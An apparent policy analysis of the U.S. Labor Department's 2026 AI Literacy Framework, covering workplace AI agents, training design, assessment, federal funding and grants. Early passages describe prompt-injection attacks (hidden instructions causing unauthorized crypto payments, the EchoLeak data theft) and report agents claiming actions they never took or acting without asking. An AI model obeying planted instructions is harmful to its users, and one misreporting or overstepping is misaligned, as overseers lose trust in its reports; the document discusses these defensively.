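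But protecting the data has become harder. With a chatbot, the clerk decides what to paste in. An agent with access to the whole database can open records that have nothing to do with the task, so the clerk also has to think about what the agent can open. It would be safer to let the agent read only this month's reports and save its summaries as drafts for the clerk to send. The framework has no topic on permissions, although a trainer could cover them under protecting sensitive information.

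Even professionals find permission requests hard to judge. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they respond when an agent asks to do something. The practitioners were generally comfortable with limited, low-risk access, but more reluctant about sensitive data, destructive actions and anything outside the task. They often found it hard to tell what the agent was doing out of sight. Salerno and colleagues also describe another researcher's experiment, in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions and explicitly approved most of those that went beyond what the agent should have done. Teaching workers to read permission requests is therefore unlikely to be enough, especially if the requests arrive all day. Limiting the agent's access before it starts would help more.

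Agents also create a security problem that the five areas do not cover. In an attack called prompt injection, someone hides instructions in an email or web page, and an agent that reads it may follow them as if they came from its user. Nama describes attacks in which instructions in social media posts caused people's agents to make unauthorized cryptocurrency payments. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, made it possible to steal an organization's sensitive data with a single malicious email. The clerk could write a perfect prompt, check every summary, and still lose patient data this way. Workers can't be expected to detect hidden instructions, but they can learn not to give an agent both confidential records and a way to send them out.

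Checking also becomes much harder. At 20 statements per summary, the 60 summaries contain 1,200 statements. If the agent is right 98% of the time, about 24 of them will be wrong, and checking them all at 30 seconds each would take ten hours. The Department's advice to verify outputs is still correct, but the clerk can't check every statement and still benefit from using the agent. They would need to choose what to check, perhaps the summaries of serious injuries in full and a sample of the rest.

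The clerk also has to check what the agent did, as well as what it wrote. Mittal and colleagues searched 163,487 Reddit posts for complaints about how agents had handled tasks and found 6,623 accounts of failures, which they sorted into 23 types. In about 10% of the accounts, agents reported actions they had never taken. One agent reported updating 15 files when one of them still needed the change. In other accounts, agents ignored instructions, took serious steps without asking, or kept running without making progress.

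The same researchers then showed short scenarios to 73 experienced users, who tended to rate the more serious types of failure as harder to notice. The percentages show what a course would need to cover, but not how often agents fail, because the posts came largely from programmers and people rarely post about tasks that went well. One participant had learned to look at a list of the actual changes instead of trusting the agent's summary. For the clerk, the equivalent would be opening the sent-mail folder.

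It is less clear who should be responsible for an agent's mistakes. The Department's rule puts responsibility on the worker. Nama argues that with agents it spreads across several parties, any of which may or may not have controlled the decision that caused the harm. Each view fits some cases. If the clerk lets the agent email the committee and doesn't check the drafts, the clerk is plainly at fault. But if the hospital provides an agent that can only run with full access to every record, the clerk has little control over what it reads. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends that professions or institutions limit delegation according to how sensitive the task is, alongside training for the people involved. The hospital would then be responsible for the limits it set, and the clerk for staying within them.

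A course that taught these skills would have trouble testing them. In *Beyond AI Literacy*, Verí (2026) reviewed 24 publications, mostly on ways of measuring how well people use AI. None contained a validated test of the full set of skills needed to supervise an agent, such as granting the smallest necessary permission, recovering when the agent goes wrong, and distinguishing an agent's claim that it has finished from evidence that it has. Asking people to rate themselves is a poor substitute. Across three studies of AI literacy in general, Verí found almost no correlation between people's self-ratings and their test scores (0.055, where 1 would be a perfect match), although all three studies came from the same research program.

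Verí suggests adding realistic job tasks to the existing tests, an idea that still needs validation. A simple task for the clerk could involve an agent that reports sending all 60 summaries when it has sent only 58, and the clerk would have to discover the error.

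## The seven delivery principles: how the training is meant to be taught

The second half of the framework covers the seven delivery principles. The U.S. Department of Labor believes that programs using both these principles and the five content areas "may be especially effective", but cites no research for this.

The principles are easier to judge when applied to a single course. Suppose an American Job Center offers twelve job seekers four two-hour sessions over two weeks, with one trainer and a room of computers. One participant is a former bookkeeper who knows spreadsheets well but has never used a chatbot. Another is a warehouse worker who hopes to become a dispatcher and does everything on a phone. A third is a recent high school graduate who uses chatbots every day and doubts there is much left to learn.

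### Before the first session

The center has to deal with the fourth principle, "Address Prerequisites to AI Literacy," before the others. The Department reasons that training can succeed only if people have the basic computer skills, devices and internet access to take part. Its most concrete suggestion is a simple diagnostic to find out who is ready.

The center could use Northstar's free online tests instead of writing its own. They are for adults who may lack the computer skills that jobs require. Six of the 16 parts cover essential computer skills, four cover software, and six cover everyday uses of technology. People who don't pass a part get results that point them to relevant lessons, and people who pass at an approved site can earn a certificate.

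Suppose three of the twelve can't attach a file or work with two windows open. The Department proposes "light-touch refreshers" for such gaps, and an extra hour in the computer room might be enough. Someone who has never used a keyboard would need more than that, and the center would do better to send them to a basic computer class and hold a place for them on the next AI course.

The warehouse worker may do badly on a computer and still be quick on a phone. People often build their first digital skills on smartphones, as Northstar (2025) recognized when revising its tests. The Department suggests materials that work on phones and slow connections. This matters in places like Colorado's San Luis Valley, where 15.5% of households had no home broadband, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Establishing the Colorado Applied AI Workforce Initiative* (2026). The warehouse worker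 could practice prompts on the phone at home. But comparing a report with its summary is awkward on a small screen, and a dispatcher will probably need to use a computer.

Northstar's results would not measure how well anyone uses AI, so the trainer could also hand out a one-page workplace report and an AI-written summary containing eight planted errors. Participants would have 15 minutes to mark the errors and underline anything in the report that they wouldn't paste into a public chatbot. The confident graduate might find only two errors, which would fit the weak link Verí found between self-ratings and test scores. The Department doesn't suggest this second diagnostic, but without it the center would have no baseline for measuring what people learned.

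Under "Prepare Enabling Roles", the Department argues that trainers, managers and career counselors also need training designed for their roles, because they influence how other people use AI. One approach it suggests is teaching counselors how AI affects the job search. The National Association of Workforce Boards already offers similar training with Microsoft, *Generative AI for Workforce Board Administrators, Career Coaches, and Job Seekers*, in which coaches learn to use tools such as Microsoft Copilot to summarize intake notes and help people write résumés. Intake notes can contain details of someone's health or debts, so the center would also need its own rules about which tools may process them.

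The counselor would attend the sessions and know what each participant can do, instead of meeting them for the first time at the end. The counselor's help may matter more than it seems, because the participants' next managers may have little to offer. In a 2025 survey that HR Dive described, more than half of hiring managers said their companies lacked the resources to train workers effectively on AI.

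### Three sessions of practice

The first session follows the principle "Enable Experiential Learning". The Department favors hands-on use because it lets people see how their instructions change the result. It suggests having learners work with badly written prompts and compare the AI's work with their own.

At the job center, each participant writes by hand the opening of a cover letter for a real job posting. They then ask a chatbot to "write a cover letter", and then give it the posting, a résumé and some instructions about tone. They compare the three versions and decide which one they would send. Participants spend most of the two hours typing, reading and disagreeing, with few slides.

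The trainer should have everyone use an invented résumé at first, because a real one contains an address, a phone number and an employment history. Feedback is also harder to provide than the Department's list suggests. In a 40-minute exercise, one trainer has little more than three minutes for each of twelve people. Working in pairs would help, and so would training some learners to support the others, which the Department also suggests.

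The Department recommends "Embed Learning in Context" because people take up AI more readily, and remember more, when it fits work they know. The most useful of the Department's approaches is to teach through the tasks of a particular occupation. In the second session, the bookkeeper has the chatbot list unusual charges in a set of invented invoices, and the warehouse worker uses it to turn a page of rough notes into a handover for the next shift.

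Matching exercises to a learner's work is simpler in a Registered Apprenticeship, where the learner already has an employer and an occupation. The Department has since opened a website to help such programs add AI skills (*US Department of Labor launches website to build artificial intelligence skills*). A class of twelve job seekers, by contrast, might be looking for eight kinds of work. A trainer is unlikely to write eight exercises for one afternoon, so some of the class will probably have to use a task from a related field.

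The Department also suggests fitting a course to one employer's tools, policies and goals. Suppose a local delivery company is hiring and offers the center its own AI tool and examples. Some participants might get interviews, but they would learn that company's menus and templates, and its rule that staff may enter customers' names into the tool. Doing the same with a free chatbot in another job could expose private data.

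The center could accept the offer for the first hour. In the second hour, participants would repeat the task with a different tool and a policy that forbids using customers' names. They would get less practice with the company's system but would find out which of their new skills still worked elsewhere.

The third principle is about "complementary human skills". The Department calls AI tools "amplifiers of human input" and argues that their value depends on the user's knowledge and judgment. One approach is to give learners scenarios in which they weigh personal, legal or company values before acting on an AI's output.

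In a good scenario for job seekers, a chatbot edits a résumé and adds "experienced with AI tools". Some people would be tempted to leave the phrase in. Data from the hiring platform Greenhouse show that 32% of job seekers have claimed AI skills they don't have, according to Axios' *The dimming job market's bright spot* (2025). The class could discuss what a person can honestly write after four sessions and how they would back it up in an interview. During this discussion, an observer would see people turn away from their screens and explain their reasons to each other.

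Another exercise depends on knowledge of the work. The chatbot drafts a delivery schedule that sends two trucks to the same loading dock at the same time. The warehouse worker spots the problem at once, but the graduate misses it. If AI does amplify what people bring to it, someone new to a field has less for it to amplify, and eight hours of AI training won't teach them the field.

### The last session and the referral

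The fourth session starts with a final task. Participants get a new report and a new summary with eight errors, and correct the summary with the help of a chatbot they haven't used before. Each participant then meets the counselor to plan a next step.

The Department includes the principle "Create Pathways for Continued Learning" because tools change and many jobs need more than the basics. Its most practical approach is to link further learning to an occupation. Each person should leave the training with the name of a course, a start date and someone to call. A bookkeeper might go on to a class in current accounting software, and a warehouse worker to a computer class and then to logistics training that the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act might fund.

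The Department also encourages programs to point people toward careers in AI, such as AI product specialist, prompt engineer and data analyst. Prompt engineers write and refine instructions for AI models. A few years ago some employers offered up to $200,000 for this work, but the evidence that prompt engineering was a viable career was already poor when the Department published its list.

In May 2025, TechSpot quoted Allison Shrivastava, an economist at the job site Indeed, as saying of prompt engineering that she was "not seeing it as a standalone job title". Employers usually made it part of other jobs, such as machine learning engineer. Korn Ferry's *The Hottest Job of the Year Goes Cold* reports that when Microsoft asked 31,000 workers in 31 countries which new roles their companies were considering, prompt engineer came second from the bottom.

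Prompting has held up better as a skill. *Demand for AI skills has doubled over the last year* (Munday, 2025) listed prompt engineering among the five AI skills that employers requested most. The Department also mentions it as a subject to study after the basics, and that advice is easier to defend. Explicit demand started low, however. In May 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that generative AI terms appeared in only about three of every 1,000 job postings. Mentions of AI skills rose later that year.

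Job titles are imperfect evidence. Standard data can miss work created by new technologies, according to Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn't keeping up with jobs*, so some prompt engineers may have other job titles. But the fast-growing AI jobs are mostly out of reach for this class. Postings for forward-deployed engineers, who build AI into a client organization's systems, rose from about 300 to more than 5,000 in a year, according to LinkUp's *Inside the AI Revolution*, but those jobs are for experienced engineers.

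CSET's *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* distinguishes people who build AI systems from people who use AI in other roles. Nearly everyone in a job-center course will be in the second group, so a counselor would help a bookkeeper more by presenting AI as an addition to bookkeeping than by suggesting a new career as a prompt engineer.

### Keeping the course up to date

The seventh principle is "Design for Agility". The Department points out that new AI tools and uses appear, and old ones become obsolete, every few months, so a fixed curriculum soon goes out of date. It recommends building courses from separate units that a trainer can replace or reorder.

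To see this, an observer would have to return six months later and check what had changed. By then, the chatbot from the first session might be able to send email by itself, so the trainer could shorten the unit on wording prompts and add one on what an AI agent may do without asking permission.

Revising a course makes its results harder to compare. Suppose participants in the spring course found an average of three planted errors at the start and five at the end, while those in the fall course, which had a new unit, went from four to seven. The new unit may explain the larger gain, but the fall errors may also have been easier to spot, or the fall group may have included more people with office experience.

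Bogart, Warrier and colleagues (2025), in *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited*, ran into this problem at Carnegie Mellon University. They taught AI skills to two groups of 13 trainees in a US Navy robotics program. After the first group, they dropped 17 of the 30 questions on their AI literacy test as obscure, outdated or off topic, and wrote 13 new ones. One of the original questions had assumed that a person could identify an AI by making ironic remarks, which newer models handle quite well. The changes were sensible, but they meant that the two groups' total scores could not be compared.

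The center could keep half of its planted errors the same in every course, change the rest, and use only the unchanged ones to compare spring with fall. With twelve people and four errors, this would still be a crude measure, so several centers would need to use the same errors and combine their results. They would also have to keep those errors out of the practice sessions.

### No test, levels or minimum hours

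The last approach the Department lists under agility is to evaluate whether participants are gaining practical, transferable AI skills and to use the findings to improve the course. This is the closest the framework comes to a standard for results. The framework includes no test, proficiency levels, minimum hours or credential.

The Department's reason is that programs should be free to choose whatever "best drives measurable AI skill development outcomes in their own contexts". There is a good case for this, since jobs differ and a national test from February 2026 might already need new questions. Minimum hours would be easy to enforce but would reward attendance rather than skill. In GovCIO Media & Research's *New DOL Framework Prepares Workers for Human-AI Collaboration*, Amanda Bickerstaff, who heads the nonprofit AI for Education, praised the framework for not being static.

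Funders will find it hard to compare courses using the framework. A local workforce board might receive two bids, one for a one-hour video course in which each person types a few prompts about their own job, at $20 a head, and one for the center's eight-hour course, at $300. Both bidders can write a page explaining how they cover the five content areas and follow the seven principles. The board can see that one course is longer, but the framework gives it no way to judge whether people learn fifteen times as much, or even twice as much.

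Early critics found the framework too general, according to *Reassurance on AI* in The Job, a newsletter on education and work. Caroline Treschitta of the National Skills Coalition, which welcomed the framework, wanted policies that connect basic digital skills to credentials that industries recognize. Pham (2026) argued in *Knowing how to use AI tools is not the same as knowing* that college AI literacy programs should be tested across institutions and judged by what students can do afterward.

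The Department could let each program choose its own tasks and still ask it to report participants' scores from before and after the course, who graded them, and how many people left early. The last figure matters at a job center because people leave when they find work. If the most capable participants get jobs in the second week, the average final score will make the course look worse than it was.

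A trainer can test whether a skill is "practical" with a task like those in the class, but has to change something to test whether it is "transferable." This is why the center's final task uses an unfamiliar chatbot and a new report. The Navy program went further, ending with a competition on systems the trainees had never seen.

### Tests from elsewhere

Some job centers may soon need a test of AI literacy. *Artificial Intelligence (“AI”) in the New Jersey Workforce Development System* (2026), a 20 April notice from the New Jersey Division of Career Services, suggests that local boards assess people's AI literacy at intake and use the results to plan their training, but it doesn't name a test.

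Verí identifies two short candidate tests of basic knowledge. The 12-question AICOS-S has norms from 2,131 German-speaking adults, whose median score was 8. A center could give it in a few minutes to see roughly where a group stands, but it is less suitable for judging one person's progress. Its reported reliability and spread of scores imply that chance can easily move a result by a point or two, so someone who goes from 7 to 9 may not have learned anything. An American center would also need to check that the norms apply to its clients.

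The other candidate, GLAT, has 20 multiple-choice questions about generative AI. Its developers validated it with 355 people in higher education. In a group of 83, GLAT scores predicted performance on tasks with an AI tool better than self-rated ChatGPT skill did. This is useful evidence that the questions measure more than vocabulary, but college students are not very representative of a job center's clients.

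Questions set in a workplace may suit the center better. For the Navy competition, Bogart and colleagues wrote multiple-choice scenarios that required a decision. In one, an AI model predicts landing-gear failures, but the engineers' reports used to check it are often vague, with descriptions such as "mechanical issue". Trainees had to work out that inconsistent labels could stop the model from learning useful patterns. Scores on these scenarios correlated strongly with some of the competition's other tasks, while the general AI literacy tests did not broadly predict performance.

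This result comes from so few trainees that a larger study could easily change it. Also, AI experts wrote the scenarios without help from naval experts. But the format is cheap, and anyone with an answer key can mark it. The center could write a scenario about a chatbot that summarizes customer complaints, half of which say only "bad service", and ask what a manager can safely conclude.

Employers may prefer a certificate to a score. OpenAI has launched a course, AI Foundations, that can count toward a full certification, which also requires further courses and a hands-on project. The course's pilot partners include Walmart and the office of Delaware's governor. ETS, a testing organization, and Credly, a credentials company, are helping with quality and portability. Chaya Nayak of OpenAI told a House committee that learning leads to opportunity only if employers can "see and trust the skills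 people are building".

That is a fair point, but OpenAI has an interest in how many people learn to use AI and which tools they learn on. A job center should find out how much of the certificate would still apply to a competitor's product. Two days before the framework came out, ETS announced its own assessment of AI literacy and ethical judgment (*Praxis Launches Adapt AI*, 2026), but it is for schoolteachers, so it doesn't solve the center's problem.

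In August 2026, the Federation of American Scientists proposed separating teaching from assessment. In a Colorado pilot, 1,000 people would train on real or realistic work tasks, build a simple agent with limited powers, and receive a portable record of independently assessed skills. Independent assessment is valuable because a provider that grades its own students has a reason to be generous, but it would add to the cost of a short free course.

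The center has to decide how to combine the results of whichever tests it chooses. An average would let a participant make up for pasting a Social Security number into a chatbot by writing an excellent prompt. Verí suggests considering rules under which strength in one area can't cancel a serious failure in another, though nobody has yet tested whether such rules lead to better decisions. Nobody has validated a pass mark for the workplace either, so the center couldn't tell an employer what score makes someone AI literate. It could still tell its workforce board that participants now find five errors out of eight instead of three.

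## How voluntary guidance reaches programs, states and employers

A job center, college or company can ignore the AI Literacy Framework without breaking any federal rule. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Workforce Development Programs at the Department of Labor* (2026), a July briefing for Congress, organizations with federal workforce grants don't have to use the framework or follow the Department's earlier letter on AI training. The laws that authorize the Department's training programs don't explicitly mention AI.

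The Department has more influence through funding. It has told states that they may use existing funds for AI training, and it has asked for AI literacy in grant competitions, though often without mentioning the framework.

### What employers have to do

Employers have even less of a legal duty to follow the framework than grantees do, but some law firms suggest that it shows what the government expects of them. Fisher Phillips' *Labor Department Shows Employers How to Boost AI Literacy for Workers* acknowledges that the framework creates no legal requirements, but adds that it "signals DOL's expectations" about AI training. Parker Poe's *U.S. Department of Labor Issues AI Literacy Framework* similarly presents the framework as a guide to what "regulators expect" of organizations that adopt AI.

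The claim rests on little more than the framework's advice to employers. Most of that advice describes what they "can" do, though in one sentence the Department writes that they "should" identify tasks where AI could help and decide what level of literacy each role needs. ETA, which issued the framework, does not police workplaces. Other parts of the Department enforce wage and safety laws, but the framework contains no requirements for them to enforce. Fisher Phillips cites no statute, regulation or case that would oblige an employer to meet the supposed expectations. Ballard Spahr more accurately calls them the Department's "aspirations".

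The framework could conceivably matter in a lawsuit. If an employee pastes a client's records into a public chatbot and the client sues the company for negligence, the client's lawyer might cite the framework as evidence that a careful employer would have trained its staff. The company could answer that the framework is voluntary and sets no minimum training hours or test, so it would be hard to show that the company had not met it.

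Fisher Phillips recommends that employers find out where staff already use AI (including unofficially), write rules on data protection and prohibited uses, and train managers before everyone else. This advice is sound whether or not one gives weight to the Department's hint. Following it would protect a company against privacy claims and embarrassing mistakes, which is a better reason to act than the hint.

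In the European Union, by contrast, Article 4 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires companies that provide AI systems or use them professionally to take measures to ensure, as far as they can, that their staff have "a sufficient level of AI literacy". The duty, which took effect in February 2025, also covers contractors and others who operate the systems on a company's behalf. The measures should suit people's knowledge and the setting in which they use AI.

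Article 4, which sets the European duty, doesn't prescribe a course, a test or a number of hours either. A Dutch insurer and an American one could run the same two-hour workshop, and both might struggle to prove that it was enough, but only the Dutch insurer was legally required to act. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing the companies' duty with one on the Commission and national governments to encourage AI literacy, which would bring the European rule much closer to the American approach. Companies with staff in Europe should check the wording in force rather than rely on the 2024 text.

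### What federal training money can pay for

The August 2025 letter is more useful to a local workforce board than the framework is. In it, ETA explained which parts of WIOA allow spending on AI training. The letter provided no new money, but a board can cite it if an auditor questions that spending.

One of the job center's three invented participants is a recent high school graduate. If the graduate qualifies for the WIOA youth program, the center has to fit the training into one or more of the 14 services that local youth programs must include. The U.S. Department of Labor counts a general class on using AI as preparation for further education and training. It counts a talk about AI careers, or about how an industry uses AI, as labor market information. It counts training for a job that involves AI as occupational skills training.

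Local areas must also spend at least 20% of their youth funds on work experience, such as internships. ETA encourages areas to look for placements in AI-related occupations and in ordinary jobs that may use AI. For the graduate, a summer placement in a dispatch office that uses a scheduling tool would probably be easier to find than one at an AI company.

Adults can get AI instruction mainly as a career service or a training service. The former bookkeeper might take the job center's eight-hour course as a career service, which can include short classes in learning skills and digital literacy. ETA limits the first option to people whose chances of finding or keeping a job it would improve. The bookkeeper could also take a longer course as a training service, perhaps in accounting software with AI features. WIOA usually pays for such courses through an individual account, which the participant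 uses for a program from the state's list of eligible training providers.

New AI courses may not be on that list. ETA recognizes that good ones "may exist outside" it and lets local boards consider contracts with colleges or other eligible providers instead. Boards can buy a new course sooner this way, but they have to find the provider and judge the quality themselves.

The last source of money is the governor's reserve. A state may hold back up to 15% of its annual youth, adult and dislocated worker allotments for statewide activities. ETA says states can use the reserve for demonstration projects and new programs that include AI training.

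The state couldn't spend the whole $7.5 million on AI, because the reserve also pays for statewide work that WIOA requires. If it used a tenth, or $750,000, it could train 2,500 people at the job center's price of $300 a person. It could instead pay a few colleges to develop courses and compare their results, which would reach fewer people at first but might give other boards something worth copying.

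Under all these routes, AI training competes with other uses of the same money. The Department measures WIOA programs mainly by whether people get jobs, what they earn, and whether they gain credentials or measurable skills. A board choosing between a truck-driving course that leads to a license and a short AI course that leads to a certificate of attendance therefore has good reason to fund the truck-driving course. AI literacy is more likely to reach people as a few hours within another course than as a separate course.

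### When a grant makes AI literacy a condition

Competitive grants give the Department more control, because it writes the rules and chooses the winners. Sonderling, then deputy secretary, said the Department was starting to tie AI literacy to apprenticeship spending, discretionary grants, and money that passes through state agencies. MeriTalk reported that the Department would ask applicants, "What is the AI literacy piece to this grant?"

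The Department has asked that question in some competitions more than others.

| Grant round | Opened | Expected funding | Where AI comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouthBuild | December 2025 | $98 million | Applicants must describe AI literacy training to get full points for education |
| Community colleges, round 6 | February 2026 | $65 million | AI is a target industry; no points for AI literacy |
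| Reentry after prison or jail | February 2026 | $81 million | AI is a target industry |
| Rural communities, round 7 | June 2026 | $49.2 million | AI literacy is allowed but not required |
| Industry-Driven Skills Training Fund, round 2 | July 2026 | $40 million | AI is a priority industry |

YouthBuild is the clearest case of a requirement. The program teaches construction to people aged 16 to 24, most of whom left high school without a diploma, while they build or renovate housing for homeless or low-income people. When its grant competition opened on 30 December, the U.S. Department of Labor (2025) required applicants to include AI literacy in the education part of their programs and encouraged them to include it in job training too.

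The framework came out more than six weeks later, so it can't be the source of this requirement. The U.S. Department of Labor's *YouthBuild 2025*, the full announcement, links its goal for AI courses and certifications to President Trump's April 2025 order on AI education. Its definitions section doesn't define AI literacy. Applicants had 17 days to consult the framework before the 2 March deadline.

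An application could earn up to 100 points, including up to 14 for education. To get all 14, an applicant had to address four topics. The first was its academic services, "including how it will provide participants with opportunities to develop AI literacy skills". The Department did not say how it would divide the 14 points among the topics, but if they counted equally, academic services, including AI literacy, would be worth 3.5. A documented partnership with a Registered Apprenticeship program was worth four points by itself, and past performance was worth up to 24.

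An applicant might therefore lose a point or two for a poor answer on AI. That could matter in a close contest, and it is enough to make almost every applicant write something, but it is a weak incentive to design a good course.

Winning applicants must then deliver the training, but the Department will learn little about it from the program's seven performance measures. These cover jobs or further education at two points after participants leave, earnings, credentials, skill gains, service to employers, and entry into apprenticeships. The Department wants 80% of participants to earn a credential and 10% to enter a Registered Apprenticeship within a year. It set no target for AI literacy, so programs could report identical results whether they taught it for one hour or 40.

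In July 2026 the Department awarded $100 million in YouthBuild grants to 66 organizations in 32 states, slightly more money and nine more grants than it had planned. The Department's *2025 DOL YouthBuild Grant Awards* (2026) briefly summarizes each project. The University of Arkansas Pulaski Technical College has one of the most specific plans. Its 66 participants will use AI to estimate building materials, compare the results with their own calculations, and evaluate AI-generated safety checklists and construction schedules.

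The first exercise is a good way to teach both AI and construction. For example, a 24-foot wall with a stud every 16 inches has 18 gaps, so it needs 19 studs, including one at each end. If the tool gives 18, a student who has done the calculation by hand can catch the mistake, which could otherwise leave them short of lumber.

Other summaries are less informative. Instructors at Rancho Cielo, in California, will use AI to generate floor plans for tiny homes and turn them into 3D models. Alabama's workforce department offers modules in AI and digital technology as one option for participants interested in careers outside construction. Three of the first six summaries on the list don't mention AI. Those grantees may have described AI training in their full applications, but the public can't tell what that training consists of.

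### Grants that allow AI literacy or treat AI as an industry

*Workforce Opportunity for Rural Communities (WORC) Round 7*, the U.S. Department of Labor's grant announcement for the Appalachian, Delta and Northern Border regions, cites the framework by its notice number. It lists AI literacy among activities that are "also allowable, but not required", and lets grantees teach it on the job, in occupational training or in a classroom. Grantees can therefore charge an AI literacy class to the grant without having to justify including it. But every project must offer training that leads to a recognized credential and must include Registered Apprenticeships, so these will probably take most of the money and attention.

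The community college round opened on 17 February (U.S. Department of Labor, 2026), four days after the framework came out. None of the 100 points in *Strengthening Community Colleges Training Grants (Round 6)* depends on AI literacy. AI appears only in lists of industries that need workers, such as "information technology, including AI" and the construction of AI infrastructure. The timing makes the absence of AI literacy more noticeable, though officials had probably finished most of the announcement before the framework came out.

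Training people for the AI industry is different from teaching them AI literacy. An electrician who wires a data center works in AI infrastructure but may never need a chatbot for the job, and a receptionist outside the industry may use one every day. A college could win this grant with an excellent program for electricians that doesn't teach them to judge AI outputs.

The round also favors longer courses. It helps colleges create programs that qualify for Workforce Pell Grants, a new form of federal student aid for courses of at least 150 but fewer than 600 hours, lasting from eight to just under 15 weeks. An eight-hour AI course would be too short to qualify by itself, but a college could include it in a 150-hour office skills program, where it would take up about 5% of the time.

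AI has a similar role in two other funding programs. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Reentry Employment in Skilled Trades, Advanced Manufacturing, Registered Apprenticeships, and Training* offers about 20 grants. It appears to be the February round for former offenders whose target industries, according to the Congressional Research Service, include AI infrastructure and information technology. The Industry-Driven Skills Training Fund reimburses employers for training workers. In its first round, 4 of the 14 winners chose AI-related industries. The second round, which the Employment and Training Administration's *Change 1 to Training and Employment Guidance Letter 02-25* (2026) opened only to state workforce agencies, has similar priorities.

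A grant can also be justified by AI without funding any training in it. In June 2026 the Department announced Rapid Reskill grants for people who have lost their jobs. Such grants have usually gone to areas with a particular emergency, such as a mass layoff. Applicants for these grants didn't have to document one, because the Department treated the economic change "driven by AI" as the qualifying event everywhere. Participants need not have lost their jobs because of AI or be training for jobs that use it, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Department encourages grantees to teach AI skills relevant to the occupation but does not require it.

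### Apprenticeships

The Department has offered larger sums for apprenticeships, mainly to increase their number. In April 2026, it invited states and territories to apply for $85 million under a performance-based formula, with the national goal of one million active apprentices (*US Department of Labor announces availability of $85M in grant funding*). A separate program, worth $145 million according to MyChesCo's *Labor Department Highlights Job Growth, AI Skills Plan*, pays organizations for results in expanding apprenticeships. The recipients include Clark University, which received $27 million for apprenticeships in information technology, and the ASE Foundation, which received $25 million for automotive and truck technicians.

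AI literacy is mostly optional in apprenticeships. The U.S. Department of Labor's *AI Skills and Literacy in Registered Apprenticeship*, a web page for program sponsors, summarizes the five content areas in plain language and suggests that sponsors start with free training from outside companies. The Department labels these resources optional in the heading and states in a disclaimer that it doesn't endorse the companies or their products.

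According to MeriTalk's *Labor Department Moves to Embed AI Skills in Apprenticeships Nationwide*, the Department also plans to hire one contractor for a year, with options for four more years, to develop AI curriculum and standards and help employers adopt them. Registered Apprenticeships follow written standards that describe what an apprentice will learn. If the contractor's work leads sponsors to add AI skills to the standards for, say, medical coding, the approved standards would require those programs to teach them, even though the framework remained voluntary.

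### Who has taken up the framework

New Jersey has done more than most states to pass the framework on. In April 2026 the New Jersey Division of Career Services sent its workforce system a notice that reproduces the Department's definition and the five content areas, largely word for word. The notice replaces the seven delivery principles with the shorter advice on teaching from the August letter. A local board that read only the notice would miss the Department's recommendations to prepare managers and counselors and to build courses that are easy to update.

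Under "possible strategies", the state suggests that boards include AI in apprenticeships and on-the-job training, ask employers what they need, train their own staff, and write local policies on using generative AI. It doesn't require boards to do anything with the content areas. It also points them to SkillUp New Jersey, a free online service that offers job seekers at least 130 AI-related courses or training opportunities, though this doesn't show that the framework shaped any of them.

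The Arizona Department of Economic Security issued its *Guidance for State and Local Workforce Development Systems on TEGL 03-25* (2025) on 29 September 2025, more than four months before the framework. Officials had checked the state's WIOA policies and found nothing that would prevent AI training, and they encouraged local boards to check their own. They also suggested adding AI to existing digital skills classes and holding information sessions at job centers. The guidance is evidence that the August letter reached local programs, but not that Arizona has adopted the framework.

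Professional groups have publicized the guidance too. *What is TEN 07-25?*, from NAWDP, an association of workforce professionals, advises job-center staff to start including AI literacy in the services they already provide. Some states also advertise the Department's text-message course.

The evidence from colleges and employers is harder to interpret. The exercises at Pulaski Technical College resemble the framework's advice to compare AI's work with a person's and to move from simple tasks to harder ones. But good instructors might choose those methods anyway, and the grant required AI literacy before the framework existed. Among employers, the clearest evidence is a series of law-firm notes, which show that lawyers told their clients about the framework but not whether the clients changed their training.

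The Northeastern University survey doesn't show whether the framework has influenced employer training. Some of the training that workers reported may follow the framework, but some surely comes from software companies or from managers who have never heard of it. To find out, researchers would need to ask employers which materials they used and compare courses from before and after February 2026. A course that names the framework would be better evidence of its influence than one that only teaches people to write prompts and check the answers, because many AI courses teach those skills.

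### The promised updates

In February, the U.S. Department of Labor promised regular updates but gave no schedule for them. It also invited suggestions for industry-specific guidance, promised to explore ways to share good training models, and planned to work with companies that had signed a White House pledge to provide free AI education.

The Department does not appear to have published a revised version by early December 2026. The Congressional Research Service described the original eleven-page document in July without mentioning a revision, and the Department cited the February notice in its June announcement for rural communities. Ten months is not long for a federal agency, but the Department advises trainers to plan for tools that change every few months, and an update on agents would already be useful to them.

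The Department has made partial progress on its other promises. The apprenticeship contract could produce guidance for particular industries, since the contractor is to write curriculum and standards with employers and industry associations. The apprenticeship web page helps people find free courses, which is part of what the Department promised. But it doesn't identify which courses work best or provide a model course with its exercises and results, so a trainer in a small job center still has to choose among companies' products with only a disclaimer as a guide.

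The Department can revise or withdraw the framework without asking Congress. According to the Congressional Research Service, lawmakers could write AI into the laws governing workforce programs, which would give the policy a more permanent basis. Or they could keep the present general laws and let the Department, states and local grantees work out the details, trying different approaches and adapting as the technology changes. The second option suits a fast-changing subject, but its value depends on someone comparing the results of the different approaches, and the Department has so far required little information about AI literacy from the programs it funds.

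## The text-message course built on the framework

On 24 March 2026, less than six weeks after publishing the framework, the Department launched a text-message course called "Make America AI-Ready". Anyone in the United States can join by texting READY to 20202. Each day for seven days, participants receive a lesson, a few quiz questions and a challenge, which together should take about ten minutes. In its press release, the Department promised daily content that "directly aligns" with the framework's five content areas.

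The Department's partner is Arist, a company that delivers short courses by text message. Taylor Stockton, the Department's chief innovation officer, said the Department developed the content and Arist delivers it free, without a contracting process, according to Michigan Public's *The Labor Department wants to teach you to use AI more* (2026). Arist took part under a White House pledge to support AI education. Arist also announced that Amazon provides cloud computing and Meta advertises the course on its apps. The Department's press release doesn't mention either company.

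### Why text messages

The Department wanted to reach people without a laptop or with limited internet access. It also wanted to reach Americans who "may be a little fearful of or unsure about AI", it said in Axios' *Labor Department launches AI literacy course*. Texting suits both groups because they can start without installing an app or creating an account. The job center's warehouse worker, who does everything on a phone, could begin during a lunch break.

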